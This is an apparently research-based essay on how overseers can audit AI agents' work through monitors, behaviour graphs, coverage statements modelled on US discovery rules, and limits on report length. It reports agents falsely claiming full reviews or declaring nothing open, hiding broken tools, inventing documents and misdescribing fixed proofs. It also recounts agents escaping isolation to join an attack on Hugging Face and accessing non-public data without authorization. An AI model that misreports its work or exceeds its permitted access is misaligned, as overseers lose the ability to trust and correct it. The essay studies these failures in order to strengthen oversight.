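- FeedbackTrace uses the conversations between developers and coding agents in SWE-chat. The researchers cut each one off just before the user objected to something. The monitor has to name the decision behind the objection and cite one or two log entries as evidence.

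Only FeedbackTrace gives the monitor an action log. The other two subsets give it a program's code and description.

Sun and colleagues also designed the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph to organize this material. For an action log, an ordinary program without any AI model builds the graph in three steps. It first splits the log into pieces of evidence, each of which is either a paragraph the agent wrote or a tool call with its result, and keeps each piece's identifier and original wording. It then groups the pieces that belong to the same request, so that the monitor gets the user's request, the agent's actions and the agent's reply together. Finally, it gathers these groups by task and links each task to any earlier one it refers to. For code, each group consists of a condition, an operation and its result, and the links show which functions call or supply data to other functions.

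The table compares eight monitoring models on the original material and on the graph. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Monitor | SpecGAP: requirements found | SilentSwap: changes located | FeedbackTrace: decision identified | FeedbackTrace: evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250 → 0.326 | 0.403 → 0.455 | 0.460 → 0.485 | 0.53 → 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.513 → 0.508 | 0.54 → 0.58 |
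| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.480 → 0.493 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.378 → 0.480 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 → 0.372 | 0.262 → 0.492 | 0.415 → 0.480 | 0.54 → 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 → 0.218 | 0.288 → 0.408 | 0.258 → 0.280 | 0.34 → 0.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.420 → 0.505 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
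| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.443 → 0.518 | 0.51 → 0.57 |

The first score rewards a monitor for finding the deleted requirements and penalizes it for reporting others. The second measures how much the lines of code the monitor cites overlap with the lines that changed. The third gives full credit for naming the same decision as the reference answer and half credit for a partial match. The fourth is the share of conversations in which the monitor cited at least one of the right log entries. Two AI judges produced the first and third scores, and a program calculated the others.

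The benchmark's nine scores give 72 comparisons across the eight models, and the graph improved the score in 67. GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly worse on two FeedbackTrace scores, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on two SpecGAP scores, though one judge recorded small gains for the DeepSeek model. GPT-5.6 Sol tied on one score.

For action logs, the gains are modest. Monitors found the right evidence in 3 to 12 more conversations out of 100, and the researchers give no margins of error. The comparison is still informative because the monitors had the full history either way, so rearranging the log must account for most of any real difference.

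The graph's advantage may be greater for long logs. Sun and colleagues divided the conversations into thirds by length and averaged results from three of the models. With the original log, these models found the right evidence in 67 percent of the shortest conversations but only 42 percent of the longest. With the graph, they found it in 53 percent of the longest. The three groups contain different conversations, so something other than length could explain part of the decline.

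Partial organization could be worse than none. The researchers also tested two reduced versions of the graph on the same three models, one without evidence grouped by request and one without requests grouped by task. Subtracting the reported losses from the full graph's results gives six scores for how well the cited evidence supported the decision, and five are lower than the score for the plain chronological log. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that adding headings improves a log, and should compare the index with the raw log before relying on the index.

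Even with the full graph, no model cited a correct log entry in more than 61 of the 100 conversations. Sun and colleagues examined the FeedbackTrace failures of three models and found that the relevant entries had been in view every time. The models failed either to identify the evidence as important or to describe the decision fully, and an index can't fix either problem.

False alarms are another difficulty. A separate test used 50 conversations with a decision worth raising and 50 without. With the original log, GLM-5.3 flagged 46 percent of the conversations with such a decision and 36 percent of those without. With the graph, it flagged 54 and 16 percent, a clear improvement. But if only one conversation in 20 contained a decision worth raising, only about 15 percent of GLM-5.3's flags with the graph would be right. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 84 percent of the conversations that needed no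 flag, so an overseer would soon learn to ignore it.

These results are relevant to the heading for departures from instructions, which only a person or a model can fill in. A company that uses a model to fill it in should expect the model to miss some departures and add needless entries. FeedbackTrace is easier than real oversight in one respect, because in the main test the monitor was told that every conversation contained a decision to find.

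### Labels with false contents

The agent can also add labels in its own report. In an open-items section, it lists whatever remains unresolved or declares that nothing does. This looks like a good remedy for burial because the overseer always knows where to look.

Rocchia tested an open-items section in a pre-registered experiment, publishing his hypotheses and methods before he ran it. He used the scenario from Huang and colleagues in which a tool accepts a broad query but never returns the results. GPT-5.6 Sol read 100 logs of this kind and 100 matching logs in which the results did arrive. It had to answer the user's question and then fill in a structured record. One version of the record had only a list of findings. The other, from a code-review tool Rocchia had written, included an open-items section.

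With the simpler form, the records for 5 of the 100 logs stated that the query had not returned. With the fuller form, 29 did. A second run gave 6 and 30. According to the AI judge that coded the records, neither form led the model to report missing results when the results had arrived. The fuller form was about nine times as long and differed in other ways, so the open-items section may not account for the whole increase.

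But in 71 of the 100 logs with a missing result, the model wrote in the open-items section that nothing was open. It could detect the problem when asked directly. Before the experiment, Rocchia asked the same model whether any tool call had left data missing, and it answered yes for all 110 logs he tried, including the 100 he then used.

Every record with a false declaration had the required format, and 69 of the 71 also passed the code-review tool's further checks. A program that tests only whether a report has an open-items section and whether the agent filled it in would approve nearly all of them. If the overseer took "nothing open" to be the result of a check, she would be worse off than with no section at all.

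In a second phase, Rocchia examined the answers that accompanied the records to see whether asking for the fuller record made the model more likely to withhold an unsupported answer than telling it to be honest did. The AI judge's verdicts differed between the two conditions in only four logs. All four favoured the honesty instruction, but with so few, this could easily be chance. The judge also agreed with Rocchia on only 11 of 15 flags, short of the 80 percent he had required in advance, and he confirmed only one of the four flags on which the comparison depended. He therefore draws no conclusion about whether the record changed the answers.

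Rocchia also compared each record with the answer beside it. In the second run, all 30 records that stated the problem came with answers that mentioned it too, and none of the 70 answers that omitted the problem had a record that stated it. The open-items section therefore gave the overseer nothing here she couldn't have learned from the answer, though the comparison was unplanned and covered only one model in one scenario.

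The label, like the green check marks on the Magentic-UI checklist, did not guarantee that its contents were true. Rocchia recommends checking any declaration that nothing is open against something observable, or marking it as the agent's own claim. The check is often simple, because a query with no result leaves a visible gap in an action log, and the logging software could list every such query under its own heading. If that list has any entries and the agent has declared nothing open, a program can reject the report before anyone reads it. No simple program can decide whether an agent departed from its instructions, so the index should show who or what made that judgment.

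A label can mislead even when software fills it in correctly. In one of Sun and colleagues' demonstrations, OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran four checks on a connection to an outside service and, when all four passed, reported the connection as verified. But the checks had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. In a second run, the researchers made Codex review its evidence before reporting. It found the stored response and reported that the live connection remained unverified. This was one pair of runs on a task built to contain the flaw. An index entry reading "4 of 4 checks passed" would have been accurate in both runs, but an overseer would have needed to open the entry, or see a note of what the checks had contacted, to learn that they hadn't tested the live connection.

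## Stating what was checked and what was left out

An overseer can open a log entry to see what a check covered, but a test suite that the agent skipped has no entry. Litigants have the same difficulty with documents that the other side withholds. American discovery rules therefore require a party to disclose that something is missing, and a company can require an agent to do the same in its final report. Researchers have begun to test whether agents would make such disclosures truthfully.

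### Discovery rules that expose gaps

A party that receives a request for documents may object to part of it, perhaps because it goes back too many years, and hand over the rest. Parties often listed several objections and then produced documents anyway, which left the other side unsure whether anything was missing. Since 2015, Rule 34(b)(2)(C) has required a party that objects to state whether it is withholding any requested material because of the objection. According to the drafters' note, which the electronic-discovery organization EDRM reprints, the party can comply by stating the limits of its search, such as the dates or sources it covered, instead of listing every withheld document. Whatever lies outside those limits counts as withheld.

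Lawyers were slow to adapt. In *Fischer v. Forrest* (2017), more than a year after the change, a New York magistrate judge complained that he still saw too many responses that broke the rule, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Litigators Warned to Update Their Form File Objections and Responses*.

Rule 26(b)(5)(A) also requires a party that withholds documents as privileged, such as letters to its lawyer, to describe them well enough for the other side to assess the claim of privilege. Most parties do this with a privilege log, although the federal rules don't require one (Arnold & Porter, *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here*, 2025). Berman counts at least five kinds of log in *December 2025 Privilege Protection Amendments to Fed.R.Civ.P. 16 and 26* (2026), from those that list each document to those that describe whole categories. A party that supplies its log late or with too little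 detail may lose the privilege.

Since December 2025, the parties have had to discuss at the start of a case how and when they will describe what they withhold. The drafters' note, which Berman quotes, warns that a log produced near the end of discovery can create serious problems. It suggests handing over documents and descriptions in stages, so that a court can settle disputes early.

Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign these papers on the basis of a "reasonable inquiry", but what the signature certifies depends on the paper. For disclosures that a party owes without being asked, such as the names of witnesses it may use, the signer certifies that the disclosure is "complete and correct as of the time it is made" (*Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*). The clause on responses to the other side's requests does not contain those words.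 The drafters' note on responses, quoted in Carlton Fields' *The Role of Rule 26(g) in E-Discovery*, refers to a reasonable effort to assure that the client has provided everything available that fits the request.

Lawyers argue about the difference. McConnell (2019), writing on the Drug & Device Law blog, says that a demand to certify that discovery is complete is an insult and departs from the rules. But EDRM's *Fed.R.Civ.P. 26(g) Was Violated by Permitting Client Searches With Minimal Oversight* describes a court that applied "complete and correct" to an ordinary response. The court found that the lawyers had broken Rule 26(g) by letting their clients run the searches with little supervision.

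An agent's final report resembles a disclosure, because the agent has to volunteer what it did before the overseer knows what to ask. The agent can certify completeness for some claims, such as having opened all 100 files in a folder. It can't establish that it found every security flaw in those files, so there it can only describe a reasonable search.

### A coverage statement for the migration

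In a coverage statement, an agent reports how much of the assigned material it examined and what it left out. It gives the limits of its work, as in a response under Rule 34(b)(2)(C), and reasons that the reader can assess, as in a privilege log. It also names the check behind each figure, following Rule 26(g), which requires an inquiry before signing.

Suppose that the migration agent skipped the invoicing suite because it lacked a password, and that it compared 200 of the transferred records with the originals. Its coverage statement could read:

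> You asked me to move 40,000 records. I moved 39,688, which I confirmed by counting them in the new database. The other 312 failed a format check and are listed in log entry 5,870. I compared the contents of 200 transferred records with the originals, but not the other 39,488. I ran four of the five test suites you asked for, and all four passed. I did not run the invoicing suite because it needs a password that I don't have.

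The totals of 40,000 records and five suites come from the company's request. Nobody asked for the comparison of contents, but the total matters there too, because "I compared 200 records with the originals" sounds thorough to an overseer who doesn't know that 200 is half a percent of the records.

Because the agent gave its reason for skipping the suite, the overseer knows to supply the password. If the agent had skipped the suite because it thought the tests were unnecessary, she might instead have told it to run them. If there are many gaps, the agent can describe them by category, as in some privilege logs, provided the categories are narrow enough for her to judge the risk.

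The 2025 amendments also suggest that the company should specify the form in its instructions, before the agent has a result to defend. The agent should then report a gap when it arises, if anyone is available to respond. If the agent reported the missing password halfway through the migration, the overseer could supply it in time for the agent to run the suite.

A coverage statement doesn't replace the warning about the 312 records and the untested invoicing at the top of the report.

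### Agents asked to state their scope

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested something very close to a coverage statement. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five reviewing tasks in which agents audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review the configuration of a company's infrastructure (100), decide whether a payments service is ready for release (221), vet mathematical proofs (240), or plan a software team's work from its backlog (519). The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews.

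The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. Eight proprietary models worked in their developers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models worked in Anthropic's Claude Code. The files for every task fitted within each proprietary model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so lack of room doesn't explain why those models left files unread.

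A program counted a file as touched if a tool had shown the agent, or a subagent to which it delegated work, at least one line that appears in no other file. Seeing only the filename did not count. This measure is generous, since one line of a thousand-line file can be enough. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9 percent.

Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how the agents had reported those 774 incomplete reviews. It saw each agent's final message, any report the agent had saved, and lists of the files that had and had not reached the agent. It did not see the transcript, the workspace or the raw tool results. It sorted the reports into those that disclosed the gap, left it out, or claimed a full review. The study counted the last two groups as misleading, and together they made up 80.4 percent of the reports.

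| Outcome | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and disclosed the gap | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and did not mention the gap | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

When the researchers had the judge repeat each verdict eight times, the verdicts were unanimous for 91.1 percent of the incomplete runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether a misleading report had claimed a full review or merely failed to mention the gap. The repeats show that the judge was consistent, but its verdicts could still be wrong.

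Some of the false claims can be identified with little judgment. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 claimed to have read 221 files, "not a sample", after opening 175. It missed one of the four planted defects, which was in a file it had not opened.

A GPT-5.6-terra report was harder to fault because the agent's statement that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" was true. But a program can compile code without showing any of it to the agent, and the agent had not opened 85 of the files. The verbs made the work sound more thorough than it was. A company should therefore define the verb as well as the total. It could require reports to state how many files the agent "opened", and count a file only if its contents reached the agent.

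Models misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 left out the gap in 54 of its 82 incomplete runs and claimed a full review in only eight. Claude Opus 5 disclosed the gap in 25 runs, claimed a full review in 36, and never simply left the gap out. Requiring a numerator and denominator would have the most effect on a model like Grok-4.6, because it would have to disclose the gap or write a false number, which a program can check against the log.

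These rates don't describe agents' everyday work. Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks, which they designed mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. They made the collections large and scattered partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

### False claims and missed defects

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 percent of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the rate for agents that had touched every file. An agent will miss defects in files it leaves unread whether or not it claims a full review, but the false claim gives the overseer no reason to check those files.

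Agents that disclosed their gaps missed even more, 76.8 percent, partly because many of these disclosures came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to find. So an overseer can't take an honest coverage statement as a sign of a good review, but can use it to see that the review is unfinished and ask for the rest.

One response is to make agents read more. A separate experiment with six models and 1,200 runs either required agents to use subagents or prohibited it. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. But 93.8 percent of the reports on those incomplete reviews were misleading, compared with 80.7 percent when agents worked alone. These rates imply that misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. The company would get fewer misleading reports, but when a review was incomplete, the agent would be less likely to say so.

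One possible reason is that a main agent may pass on a subagent's claims without verifying them, which Anthropic has acknowledged Opus 5 can do. The lawyers who left the searching to their clients had much the same problem under Rule 26(g). A main agent that signs off on "all 221 files read" should take that number from the log rather than from its subagents.

### How much of a log a report can carry

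OverclaimBench compares reports with the work requested, while *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich) compares them with the work done, using 5,851 real coding sessions. In the 5,115 sessions where this comparison was possible, reports mentioned an average of 9.4 percent of their session's logged actions.

According to the paper, a report has to be shorter than a log, and one that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The method also matches each claim to at most one action, so an agent that edits twelve files and reports "I updated all twelve files" gets credit for one edit. By this measure, a report with four claims can refer to at most 7 percent of 59 actions, however well the agent chose its claims.

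They also gave a model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the log as a list of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They scored each list by F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were correct with the share of real actions that were listed, and equals 1 for a perfect list. The average over 5,289 sessions was 0.20.

This low score also owes a lot to length. If the log contains 59 actions and the model lists seven of them, all correctly, then

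F1 = 2 × 7 ÷ (59 + 7) ≈ 0.21

The migration agent could get a nearly perfect score by adding the line "5,100 reads, 840 writes, and 60 tests and checks" to its report, but the overseer would still not know that 312 customers were missing. Companies should therefore not ask agents to mention a larger share of their actions. A coverage statement can be brief because it accounts for the items in the request. The migration request contained 40,000 records and five suites, however many actions the agent took.

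The study also bears on what agents leave out. The researchers turned each plan, log and report into a sequence of action types, then compared how well the report's sequence matched the plan's and the log's. Across 2,327 sessions, the median report matched both equally well. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to match the plan better than the log, with a rank correlation of 0.55. When an agent had abandoned most of its plan, its report usually matched the plan better.

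Part of that correlation comes from the definitions. If an agent follows its plan exactly, the log contains every planned step in the same order, so the report can't fit the plan better than the log. But the definitions don't force a report to resemble a plan the agent abandoned, so drift toward the plan in those cases is stronger evidence. If such drift is typical, a migration agent that planned five suites and ran four may well write as though it ran five. A coverage statement guards against this by taking the number planned from the plan and the number run from the log.

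The study also shows that a model can be unreliable at checking such statements. The researchers used a model to judge whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules could not place. In a sample of 99 claims, the model found support for 67 percent, whereas hand coding found it for 36 percent. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when two raters always agree, was 0.185. The researchers reported this failure and drew no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3 percent of claims lacked support. Most of the model's errors favoured the agent, which is the more dangerous kind of error for an overseer who relies on the model.

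In one of the hand-checked cases, an agent reported "All tests pass" after only reading and searching test files. If the company had required the number of test suites run, the correct entry would have been zero, and a program could have found that in the log.

### Failures hidden by a required format

Agents also conceal gaps they did not choose. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools, missing files and files that lacked the necessary information. An honest agent would report the problem or disclose that it had used a substitute source. When the file-reading tool was broken, agents on average answered without doing either in 62.5 percent of cases. When a readable file with a similar name was in the same folder, they used it without saying so in 53.6 percent of cases. When asked to download a document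 that didn't exist, they made one up and saved it without any hint that it was invented in 45 percent of cases.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and results varied widely. GPT-5 always reported that the nonexistent document was missing, but it concealed the broken reading tool in 62.5 percent of cases. OverclaimBench tested newer models on tasks they could complete and still found misleading reports, so the problem does not require broken tools.

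The experiment's result on answer formats is the most relevant to coverage statements. Many tasks required the agent to choose from a list of options or return its answer in a fixed structure. When the researchers removed that requirement for three models, the concealment rate fell by 40, 35 and 22.5 percentage points. They suggest that the agents prioritized following the format over being honest.

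A coverage statement is itself a required format. If the company's form only has a field for "suites passed", an agent that couldn't run a test suite has nowhere to report that. The form needs an entry for anything the agent could not open, run or find. That entry is not enough on its own, because in the open-items experiment a model often used it to state that nothing was open.

Instructions help too. When Guo and colleagues told the same three models not to guess and to report any anomalies, concealment fell from 64–83 percent to 25–50 percent. A company should include this instruction but can't rely on it.

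### Confessions

Developers could also train models to report their gaps. Smyth and colleagues suggest that current training may do the opposite. A grader who sees only the final report may prefer a report that claims a full review over one that admits a partial review, so the model learns to claim more. They did not test this explanation. OpenAI has tried rewarding models for admitting that they could not complete impossible tasks, but the GPT-5.6 models released afterwards were misleading in 93.6 percent of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs.

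Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a different arrangement in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After the model answers, it is asked for a separate report, the confession, on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. During training, the reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that skipped a test suite therefore loses no reward by confessing this, even if hiding it in the answer earned some.

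The method rests on the assumption that admitting a fault is easier for the model than inventing a consistent cover story. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The model often confessed to faults it had concealed in its answer, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. OpenAI reported that the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 percent of cases on average. That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of faults that went unconfessed is higher.

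A model can't confess a fault that it hasn't noticed. A confession also leaves the answer unchanged, so if the migration agent claims success in its report and confesses the skipped suite elsewhere, an overseer who reads only the report won't learn about the skipped suite. The surrounding software would have to request a confession every time, compare it with the report, and show her any fault that the report left out.

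### Omissions that a coverage statement would only move

OverclaimBench's results give a rough estimate of how much an accurate coverage statement would help. Counting each run separately, the agents missed 1,702 planted defects. Of these, 58 percent were in runs with misleading reports, where the overseer would have learned from an accurate statement that the review was incomplete. Another 22 percent were in runs where the agent had already disclosed a gap. The remaining 20 percent were in runs where the agent had touched every file and could truthfully have reported covering "221 of 221" files.

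A coverage statement can cure an omission if someone other than the agent set the list of items and the log records which ones the agent handled. Unopened files, skipped test suites and untransferred records meet both conditions. The logging software can fill in the numbers for them, so the statement doesn't depend on the agent's honesty.

If the agent draws up the list of files to review, its total may already leave some out. An agent told to review "the relevant files" could decide that 60 of 221 are relevant and report that it read 60 of 60. The company can require it to report the 221 as well. When a user asks a model to research a question on the web, no such total exists. The model can then follow the practice under Rule 34 and state the limits of its search, including the sources it consulted and the dates it covered, so that the user at least knows where it didn't look.

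An agent can also skip parts of the items it checks. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8 percent covered less than half of the lines. A company could require a count of lines instead, but an agent can read a line without understanding it. Even when the agent had received every line needed to identify a defect, it left the defect out of its report about one time in six.

Smyth and colleagues saw how this can happen when they gave a model a single defective proof to approve. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. A coverage statement of "1 of 1 proofs read, every line" would have been accurate, but the overseer would have had to compare the model's version of the step with the original to catch the error.

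## Cheap volume and limited reading time

Coverage statements, pointers and indexes all give the overseer more to read, and her time is limited. The legal duties against burying facts seldom limit a document's length. Long documents are tolerable under these duties partly because whoever produces one has to pay for it, and partly because the recipient can usually get help reading it. An agent can add another page at almost no cost, and its overseer may be working alone.

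### What volume costs in litigation

RAND's *Where the Money Goes* (2012), by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras, used figures supplied by eight very large companies for 57 cases to measure what companies spend on handing over electronic documents in discovery. Typically, 73 percent of the money went to review, in which lawyers read the company's own documents to pick out the relevant ones and hold back anything privileged. Processing the files took another 19 percent and collecting them 8 percent. The companies volunteered and chose the cases themselves, so other litigants may spend differently.

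The producing side pays for all of this. A company that wants to hide a memo among a million irrelevant pages must either pay lawyers to read those pages first or risk giving the other side letters it wrote to its own lawyers. That makes volume an expensive way to hide something, but it doesn't deter everyone. Rule 34's drafters were responding to parties that mixed up their documents on purpose.

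In a lawsuit, the recipient of documents usually has lawyers, months to read and a judge who can order the other side to produce the documents again. A federal court ordered one litigant to do this with 41,000 pages. At 400 words a page, they would come to 16.4 million words. Ten lawyers reading 250 words a minute for six hours a day would finish in less than four weeks, which is tedious and expensive but possible within a lawsuit.

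The person overseeing the migration may have ten minutes to read the agent's report and no colleagues to help her. Nobody had to pay for a review of the report before it reached her.

### A model of the share read

Suppose a reader has *T* minutes, reads *r* words a minute and receives *W* words. If she can't finish:

Share read = *rT* ÷ *W*

At 250 words a minute for ten minutes, she reads 2,500 words.

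| Length of the text | Share read in ten minutes | Time to read all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 words | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 50,000 words | 5% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 500,000 words | 0.5% | 33 hours 20 minutes |

Reading faster doesn't help much. According to RAND, a trained speed reader skims about 1,000 words a minute and understands roughly half. The highest claimed rate for document review that Pace and Zakaras found was 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. A speed reader could skim at most a page and a half in that time and would have no time left to make a decision.

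Now suppose the producer gains *B* if the reader misses a certain fact, and pays *c* for each word. If the fact is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, the producer's net gain is:

Net gain = *B*(1 − *rT*/*W*) − *cW*

Each extra word lowers the chance that she reads the fact by about *rT*/*W*², which is worth *BrT*/*W*² to the producer. The producer keeps adding words until that gain is no larger than *c*. The most profitable length is therefore:

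*W* = √(*BrT*/*c*)

If the fact is worth $20,000 to the producer and human writers cost 50 cents a word, the best length is 10,000 words. The text costs $5,000, and the reader sees a quarter of it. If the price falls 10,000-fold, to $50 per million words, the best length rises 100-fold, to a million words. The text then costs $50, and the reader sees 0.25 percent of it.

Cheap text also changes which facts are worth burying. At the most profitable length, the net gain is *B* − 2√(*BcrT*), which is positive only if *B* is more than 4*crT*. With human writers, burying a fact pays only if the producer gains more than $5,000 from it. At the lower price, anything over 50 cents is enough. This threshold falls in proportion to the price of text, while the length of the document grows only with the square root of the fall in price. A producer who used to bury only large embarrassments could then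 profit from burying small ones too.

The model relies on the strong assumptions that the reader has a fixed amount of time, accepts the work without finishing the text, and is equally likely to read any word. In practice, a million-word report on a small job would make most people suspicious, and many would refuse it. Readers also start at the top, so they will read a fact in the first paragraph however long the text is. A prominence rule therefore protects facts that somebody has already recognized as material. Volume hides the other facts, such as a deletion in the log that neither the agent nor the overseer thought important.

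The boldest assumption is that the producer wants the reader to miss something. An AI system may produce a lot of text without that aim. An action log gets longer because the agent keeps working, and an agent may add a paragraph to its report because some reader might find it useful. The square-root formula doesn't predict length in these cases, but the share read is still *rT*/*W*. Padding a report takes a person time, which is a reason to stop, but an agent has no comparable reason unless someone supplies one.

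### Code that arrives faster than people review it

Software companies already have this problem with code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

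The company reached its target after ten months. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The median pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
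| Pull requests that got a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The median reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. One would expect this if each reviewer had a fixed amount of attention. With 1.5 times the reviewers, 3.1 times the pull requests and the same number of commented reviews per reviewer, the share with comments would fall from 39 percent to about 19 percent, close to the actual figure of 21 percent. However, a silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, and the data come from one company that was unusually keen on AI.

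The harm done by the lost attention is harder to determine. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. Either much of the earlier review had been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers caught the serious faults, or the harm had not yet surfaced. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects nobody has found and code that will be hard to maintain. The results do show that some of what nobody reads doesn't matter, so text can go unread without any material fact being buried.

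Some companies have stopped trying to read all the code that AI writes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. They argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems write anything too difficult for experts to understand.

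### The Hugging Face records

An incident in July 2026 produced far more text than any code review. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Many found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes how outsiders tried to read the records.

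About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. The investigators also received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. If each transcript had only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. Reading ten hours a day, they could have covered less than 0.3 percent of the text.

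The records were too long for the investigators to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 of computing credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. At 400 words a page, a thousand pages would take about 27 hours to read.

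That result could happen without anyone intending it. The analysis agents were doing what they had been told to do, and METR reports no specific case in which one lied to the investigators. A long analysis can bury a finding just as a long log can, so a company that uses AI systems to read its logs also needs a length limit and a prominence rule for the summaries those systems write.

OpenAI's own review is larger. The company has 50 petabytes of records to search for unintended activity by its agents, and the search costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which cites a Guardian report. OpenAI has said the review could take several months, according to El Balad's Arabic-language article *كارثة بـ500 ألف دولار يوميا*. At $500,000 a day, three months would cost about $45 million.

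OpenAI also calculated that one person reading 240 words a minute without a break would need about 66 million years to read 50 petabytes of plain English. This figure is not very informative, because logs contain a lot of repetition and machine data that no reviewer would read word by word. A delay reported by Bot Mutiny is more informative. In June, OpenAI's agents accessed non-public bushfire data through a New South Wales government website without authorization, and OpenAI did not discover this until September 29. Volume can explain only part of this delay of about three months, because the review began only after other incidents.

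### Length limits and the objection from omission

The simplest remedy is to limit *W*. If the overseer has ten minutes to read, the company can tell the agent to write no more than 2,500 words. One objection is that an agent with less room will omit facts, and an omitted fact is even harder to find than a buried one.

Whether a length limit helps an overseer depends on which facts the agent cuts. Suppose a 5,000-word report contains 20 material facts spread evenly through it, and she has time to read only half. If she reads a random half, she sees ten of the facts on average. If the agent instead cuts the report to 2,500 words by deleting half the facts at random, she reads all of it and again sees ten, so the limit neither helps nor hurts her. It helps if the agent keeps the facts she would most want to know, and hurts if the agent keeps the flattering ones.

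A length limit therefore makes the agent choose what the reader sees, which would otherwise be left to chance. That is an improvement only if the company also requires the report to include certain things, such as facts that undercut the main conclusion and what the agent left unchecked. Under those rules, omitted information is also easier to catch than buried information. If a checker finds 312 rejected records in the log and the report doesn't mention them, the report clearly breaks the rules. If the report mentions them on page 40, she first has to argue that this was too late.

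The objection is weak for very long reports. If the overseer reads only 2,500 words, she has a 0.5 percent chance of seeing a fact at a random place in a 500,000-word report, so she loses almost nothing if it is deleted. The objection is much stronger against cutting a 3,000-word report to 2,500 words, since she would have read 83 percent of it anyway. A company might reasonably let an agent exceed the limit a little but never by a factor of ten.

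A word count is only a rough measure of reading time. An agent can stay within a word limit by using abbreviations and dense tables that take longer to read than ordinary sentences, so the company should occasionally time people reading the reports.

### Budgets for the reader

A limit on the length of each report doesn't protect someone who receives many of them. If 1,200 agents each wrote a 500-word report, one overseer would need 40 hours to read them all. The limit should be set for each reader and cover everything she has to read.

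Researchers at OpenAI could spend little of such a budget on each hour of agent work. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. If a researcher spends a tenth of an eight-hour day reading her agents' reports, she has 48 minutes for nearly 25 hours of their work. That is a little under two minutes, or about 480 words, for each hour an agent worked. A company that calculated this figure before adding more agents would at least know how much less attention each hour of their work would get.

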